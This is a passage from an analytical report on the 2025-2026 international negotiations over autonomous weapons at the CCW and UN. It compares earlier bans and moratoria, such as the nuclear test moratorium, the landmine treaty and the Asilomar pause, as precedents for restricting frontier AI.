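Russia called the 3 September draft "another step in the right direction" and asked for more changes. Belgium warned against diluting it further. Someone familiar with the talks later described the editing to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts". At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But it called the agreed elements "no minor feat" and a solid basis for negotiations.

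### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it shows more clearly how many states want to move towards negotiation. On 6 November 2025, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The resolution asked CCW members to work towards completing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation".

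On 29 October 2026 the committee went further, calling on the CCW in a new resolution to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 in favour, with 5 against and 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

Support grew even though the request became stronger. But these resolutions are not legally binding, and "an instrument" need not be a treaty, so a government can vote for them in New York and still oppose binding rules at the talks in Geneva.

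The number of states that want negotiations is a better guide to support for a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Those 70 were a majority of the membership, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot force a decision.

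### Plans for the Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. The September report recommended only that members endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious formal proposal, for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. The expert group had just spent the same total, 30 days, on a non-binding report.

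On 22 October, France and Germany joined a group of 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*. Britain told the September preparatory meeting that it wanted a new mandate inside the CCW that could "command broad support". British voters may be keener on a treaty than their government. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons.

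China told the same meeting that it supported developing rules for new technologies and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone. It neither asked for a binding treaty nor ruled one out.

The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed a five-year, non-binding process. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. Both could therefore accept more meetings, but they objected to a commitment about what the meetings should produce.

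### The week in Geneva

Russia's first objections were about who could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. Russia would agree to the agendas only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". Under its terms, the whole slot would end if any member complained of a breach.

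The main target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself, which delayed the talks on weapons.

Schialer's plan had clear majority support early in the week. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist describes the same group a little more cautiously, as states that support negotiating one or are open to it. If all 98 were CCW members, they made up about three-quarters of the membership.

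The final wording came out of closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the sequence:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
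| Friday night | Several versions, ending with an instrument that has "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The text had already lost its legal force by 2:00. Russia then reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and the other members gave up both. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If that is correct, the delegation could not have accepted "negotiate", however the surrounding text was worded.

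Løvold's account of the closed meetings relies partly on unnamed sources, but other reporting supports its outline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story from the Friday evening, described repeated Russian objections and a draft that already put off binding rules.

Under the outcome, the expert group will draft an instrument over two years, with sessions in March and August 2027. In 2028 it will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and CCW members will then decide by consensus.

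### Progress or delay

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it negatively, since Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the French news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, also led with the progress.

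This view has some merit. The new mandate calls for an instrument and sets a date, while the 2023 mandate called only for elements of one. Without a decision, the expert group would have had no mandate for 2027. Brazil, one of the seven states that had proposed a treaty, argued on the last day that leaving with nothing would be "terrible for the world".

Campaigners saw the agreement to hold more talks as a delay. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

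The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" matters less than the attention it received suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and five years later the Assembly adopted a binding treaty. Unlike that resolution, the CCW mandate doesn't specify a convention as the product, and this is a much greater concession than the change of verb.

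Deferring the question also makes it easier for opponents to block a treaty later. Under Schialer's plan, a state that disliked the result would have had to reject a finished protocol in 2028. The adopted mandate allows such a state to accept the text and object only to making it binding, so it can present itself as constructive while preventing any new legal duty.

The critics therefore have the better case on binding law. The same two powers weakened the text in September and the mandate in November, and the mandate gives them no reason to act differently in 2028. Supporters of the compromise are right that the talks survived and that the next draft could be more complete. The 2027 drafts will give an early sign of which side's point matters more, depending on whether they restore explicit prohibitions and the clause on manufacture.

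### Whether alarm weakened the campaign

In *When stigmatization does not work* (*AI & Society*, 2022), Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek offer a different explanation for the lack of a treaty. They argue that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots "over-securitized" the issue, meaning that it spread fear without getting the rule that the fear was supposed to produce.

Solovyeva and Hynek compare autonomous weapons with landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which are fairly definite objects with visible victims. Autonomy is harder to define and picture because it is a feature that many different weapons can have. They argue that campaigners got around this by using images from science fiction and linking the issue to fears that people already had. This attracted many supporters with different concerns, but it also distorted the subject that diplomats had to regulate. They recommend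 a more modest agenda and a more expert debate.

Campaigners still use such images. The Future of Life Institute made the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, about tiny drones that hunt people, and used the same word in the title of its statement on the November result. Portraying a weapon as cheap and unstoppable could make some generals want it more.

But events since 2022 fit the thesis poorly. The expert group spent three years on technical and legal detail, agreed on a characterisation and produced a modest report, much as Solovyeva and Hynek had recommended. The United States and Russia still weakened the report. Support for negotiations also grew quickly while the campaign kept its alarming name. The objections on record concern existing law, military advantage and national discretion, none of which depends on how campaigners talk.

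The consensus rule is a simpler explanation for why members failed to adopt a negotiating mandate in 2026. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the 128 members could have started negotiations, and the November count suggests that treaty supporters probably had that many votes. The thesis may help explain why the issue took so long to mature, or why military officials distrusted the campaign, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of the 2026 failure.

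### Promises instead of law

States that oppose a treaty often prefer political declarations, which create no legal duties. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. These states promise to check that their weapons are lawful, train the people who use them, test systems thoroughly and be able to deactivate those that behave in unintended ways.

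A declaration has the advantage that a few governments can write it quickly and no outsider can veto it. The American text also covers military AI in general, including software that recommends targets to an officer, which the CCW characterisation mostly leaves out. A government that follows the American text would probably have safer weapons than one that follows nothing.

It doesn't prohibit any weapon, however, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. A government that has endorsed it can also drop its promise without breaking the law. At an international summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China declined. Declarations are useful for spreading good practice among armies that already want it, but they are a weak substitute for a prohibition.

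### Staying or leaving

The Future of Life Institute responded to the November result with the statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), whose title also includes the words "We must take the issue elsewhere". The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process. The model for such a process is the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW after its consensus process had produced weaker rules.

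States could also pursue a treaty through the General Assembly, which can adopt one by a vote. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated it. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a majority would support a negotiating mandate, though fewer states would probably ratify the resulting treaty.

Russia considers the CCW the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons and calls discussion elsewhere counterproductive. Britain also wants to keep the talks in the CCW. Their strongest argument is that a treaty binds only the states that join. An agreement without the United States, Russia and Israel would not legally restrict some of the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons, and states that face those armies might stay out too.

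The military powers' presence in the CCW matters most if the aim is to prevent an arms race, and in that case it is worth some delay. If the aim is to establish that machines should not choose people as targets, like-minded states can begin without those powers. Their treaty could stop its members from building these weapons, buying them or supplying parts. It could also include the clause on manufacture and the ban on targeting people that the CCW text lacks.

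Supporters of a treaty can attend the 2027 sessions while preparing their own text, ready for a vote or a separate conference if the CCW's instrument turns out to be voluntary. The extra work would burden small delegations, but blocking a binding protocol in Geneva would no longer prevent one elsewhere. Russia and the United States would then have some reason to accept moderate rules that they had helped to write, instead of leaving other states to write stricter ones. Without that pressure, they would lose almost nothing by using the same veto in 2028.

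## What earlier bans and moratoria achieved

Both supporters and opponents of extraordinary measures cite history. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, wrote that the precautions biologists took with genetic engineering in the 1970s "proved effective", but that a ban on AI research would drive it underground. Arguments from precedent have three steps:

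1. A past measure worked, or failed.
2. Certain features of the technology and the people involved explain the result.
3. AI shares those features, so a similar measure would have a similar result.

Judging whether an earlier ban or moratorium worked is harder than it looks, because "worked" can mean that people complied or that their compliance prevented harm. Historians can usually establish compliance, but to show that it prevented harm, they have to know what would have happened without the restriction.

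Critics mostly attack the third step. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect than a bomb and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the history, but predicting from it that an AI pause would hold still requires the two cases to be similar.

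### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), the letter in which they made the request, acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the halt to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and resolved some of the open questions.

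Every scientist in the field observed the halt, although it had no legal force and no inspectors, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It ended seven months later with a conference at Asilomar in California, where about 150 scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk. They still deferred a few, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

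Compliance with the Asilomar precautions was excellent, but there turned out to be almost no danger to prevent. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found it unclear whether the precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Researchers used specially weakened bacteria, which were hardier than they had thought. Grace also points out that the value of a precaution depends on the size of the disaster. If dangerous organisms escape about once a month, halving that rate halves the harm from a stomach bug, but it delays the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation.

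The biologists also gave up very little. Their field had no industry yet, and they delayed a few experiments for seven months. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000 concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because of commercial conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies have far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974 did.

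Blue and Hogan also object to letting a technology's developers decide which of its risks to discuss. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately left out military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. AI developers who designed their own pause could similarly limit it to the risks they preferred to discuss.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958. Time reported that they promised to stop for one year, provided the Soviet Union set off no explosions that their monitors could detect. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped as well. This informal halt had no inspections but lasted almost three years. It didn't bind France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960.

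The three governments failed to agree on a permanent ban. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy and discover how much Moscow had exaggerated its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium was delaying new weapons and endangering national security (U.S. State Department, *Summary of Print Volume VII*). The National Security Archive (2003) attributes the moratorium's collapse to pressure for testing on both sides.

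The Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year. Weapons laboratories had continued designing bombs during the moratorium, so they had plenty to test afterwards. Critics of an AI pause fear that unused chips and algorithms would build up in the same way.

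The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance. It still allowed underground tests, the issue that had blocked a full ban. President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1961 because it needed no inspections, but Moscow rejected it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. More than 100 other countries later joined the treaty, though France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere for years. The superpowers mostly complied. American officials noted Soviet "technical violations", but both sides avoided accusing each other in public, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013).

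The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but barely limited the arms race. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it. The Nuclear Museum cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

The moratorium and the treaty covered the same weapon and involved the same main governments, so comparing them is unusually informative. The treaty lasted because cheating was easy to detect and weapons designers could still test underground. Underground testing is also why the treaty did so little to stop new weapons. A cap on the largest AI training runs could have the same weakness if developers achieved similar results with smaller runs and better algorithms.

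### Blinding lasers, 1995

Members of the CCW adopted a protocol in October 1995 against lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It bars states that join from using or transferring such weapons, but not from making them. It has no inspections and no end date. China was advertising a portable blinding laser that year, and the United States cancelled a similar project that October. Both countries later joined, as did Russia. No army is known to have used these weapons on a large scale since.

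Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like the precedent of the blinding-laser protocol because states acted before there were many victims, and did so by consensus in the same convention where the present talks are stuck. But states gave up little. Their armies could keep lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and had many other ways to disable a soldier. The protocol also does not prohibit blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful use. It shows that states can ban a weapon before it has caused mass harm, but is much weaker evidence that they would give up one they badly want.

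Nor does it show that inspections are unnecessary. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has none either. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there was no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's first 50 years. But the Soviet Union, which had joined, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for most of the first two decades.

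### Landmines, 1997 to 2026

The campaign against anti-personnel landmines moved outside the CCW after talks there had produced only modest limits. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a full ban, and 122 did, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. They report on their own compliance, and other members can ask for explanations or send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty has no routine inspections.

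By 2025, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Greece and Ukraine had missed their deadlines by more than 15 years. The Mine Ban Treaty may also have influenced countries outside it. The United States never joined, but Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that it made no new mines, used mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

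Then the members most exposed to Russia began to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. The treaty doesn't let a country at war withdraw, so Ukraine declared that it had "suspended" the treaty, but the other members rejected this. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed geographic limits on US use of mines.

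The mine ban treaty still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, so the total is a poor measure of its success.

Only five countries left, but they had a strong military reason to want mines. The rule against leaving in wartime also gives a threatened government a reason to leave before a war starts. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW could have the same problem, with members complying for decades until some expected to fight.

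### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Some virologists make viruses more dangerous to study how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. It asked researchers with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began requiring a special review before funding such experiments.

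Officials checked compliance mainly through grant applications and reports, so they first had to decide which experiments counted. In 2016 the NIH let a bat coronavirus project, carried out partly in Wuhan, continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report promptly that one modified virus had made mice sicker. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH also said the viruses in the project were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

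The review system didn't settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new funding pause. A government can easily halt work it funds, but private investors fund most frontier AI. Exemptions could also weaken an AI pause, as they weakened this one.

### Heritable genome editing after 2018

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways that a child could pass on. At a 2015 meeting modelled on Asilomar, the organisers urged researchers not to try it in patients yet. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited.

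Four months after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They wanted each government to forbid clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while laboratory research continued. Governments never adopted a joint moratorium, so the rules still vary by country. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that about 75 countries prohibited heritable genome editing and none expressly allowed it. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

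By the end of 2025, the only other such birth publicly reported was a third child from He's own experiment, though some start-ups had begun to raise money for the research. National laws have probably deterred many clinics, but most had little reason to try, since couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. The experiment also showed that a small team could break a rule that nearly everyone else in the field accepted.

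### Where AI falls in the comparison

| Case | Military value | Capable actors | Detecting a breach | Substitutes | Harm beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Low at the time | A small research field | Fairly easy among colleagues | Other experiments | None | Kept for seven months |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Very high | Three states, then four | Easy in the air, hard underground | Few | Fallout | Collapsed after almost three years |
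| 1963 test ban treaty | High | Four states, then more | Easy | Underground tests | Fallout | Members mostly complied |
| Blinding lasers | Modest | Few states | Hard before use | Many | Very little | No known large-scale use |
| Landmines | Moderate, higher near a hostile army | Dozens of states, and armed groups | Easy after use, hard in storage | Some | Very great | Mostly kept, five exits |
| Gain-of-function pause | Disputed | Few laboratories | Easy for funded work | Some safer experiments | Laboratory accidents | Replaced by reviews |
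| Genome editing | None | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Embryo testing | Three edited children | National bans, no global pause |
| **Frontier models** | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easy for huge runs, hard for research | Existing and specialised models | Break-ins, no catastrophe | |
| **Autonomous weapons** | High | Dozens of states, and armed groups | Very hard, because it depends on software | Piloted drones, unless jammed | Little confirmed | |

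Frontier AI development most resembles nuclear testing in 1958. Two rival powers dominate, each sees great military value in continuing, and each can watch the other's largest facilities. That precedent suggests a joint halt could start without a treaty, last for months or years, and then end suddenly. However, one case is weak evidence, and the test moratorium didn't take away any company's main product. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes this kind of economic loss as the biggest obstacle, because a country can't restrict military AI without also restricting AI that makes its economy more productive.

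The paper also compares how long governments had to act. The Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, came ten years after their first large-scale use in 1915, and the full ban took until 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. If a first AI catastrophe could be irreversible, governments would have to agree beforehand. The paper calls its estimate of a shorter period for AI a conjecture.

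In the 1940s, the Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control of nuclear technology. According to one work in Hatz's review, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could object for the same reason to an AI pause that froze an American lead.

Autonomous weapons resemble landmines in that many countries can make them and some armies near a stronger enemy want them badly. They are harder to inspect than mines, and they have not yet produced the thousands of visible victims who helped the Ottawa campaign. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that arms control is more likely to succeed when it draws clear lines, and that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is one part of the Red Cross plan, is therefore a better candidate than a ban on the whole category. Like the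 protocol on blinding lasers, it would ban a specific use and leave armies with alternatives, though an infantry commander would probably miss these weapons more than blinding lasers.

### Forgotten cases

Six well-known cases can't show how often bans succeed, because people remember some outcomes better than others. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people are too pessimistic because they remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. After a state abandons a technology, people often assume that it could never have worked.

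Bans can also look more successful than they were because the failed ones are forgotten. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Germany and France, among others, declined to renew it in 1907, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War. The 1899 ban was a fixed-term moratorium on a new military technology, so it belongs in any list of precedents for an AI pause.

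Some abandoned technologies weren't useful. Teller's bomb would have been very hard to deliver and dangerous to its owner. Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

Including bans on technologies that few people wanted can badly distort a success rate. Suppose governments tried to ban 40 such technologies and succeeded with 36, then tried to ban 10 that armies and companies strongly wanted and succeeded with 2. The overall success rate would be 76%, but the rate relevant to frontier AI would be 20%.

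Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, and finds only a few cases where concern about risk, treaty commitments, reputation or public pressure seems to have been decisive. These cases are the most useful precedents for AI, but nobody has yet counted them reliably. Maas's longer list had about 160 candidate cases, and Maas said many of them still needed much more analysis.

Maas also finds that states gave up a technology on their own more easily when development was long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public opposition has probably grown since then, but AI companies now earn billions from each generation of models, which makes stopping more expensive.

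Voluntary restraint by private researchers or companies is rarer still. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Such efforts were more likely when the risks were salient, the field was small, respected scientists supported them and the government seemed likely to step in. Frontier AI now fits most of that description. These conditions make an attempt at restraint more likely, but an attempt can succeed for years and still collapse, as the nuclear test moratorium did.
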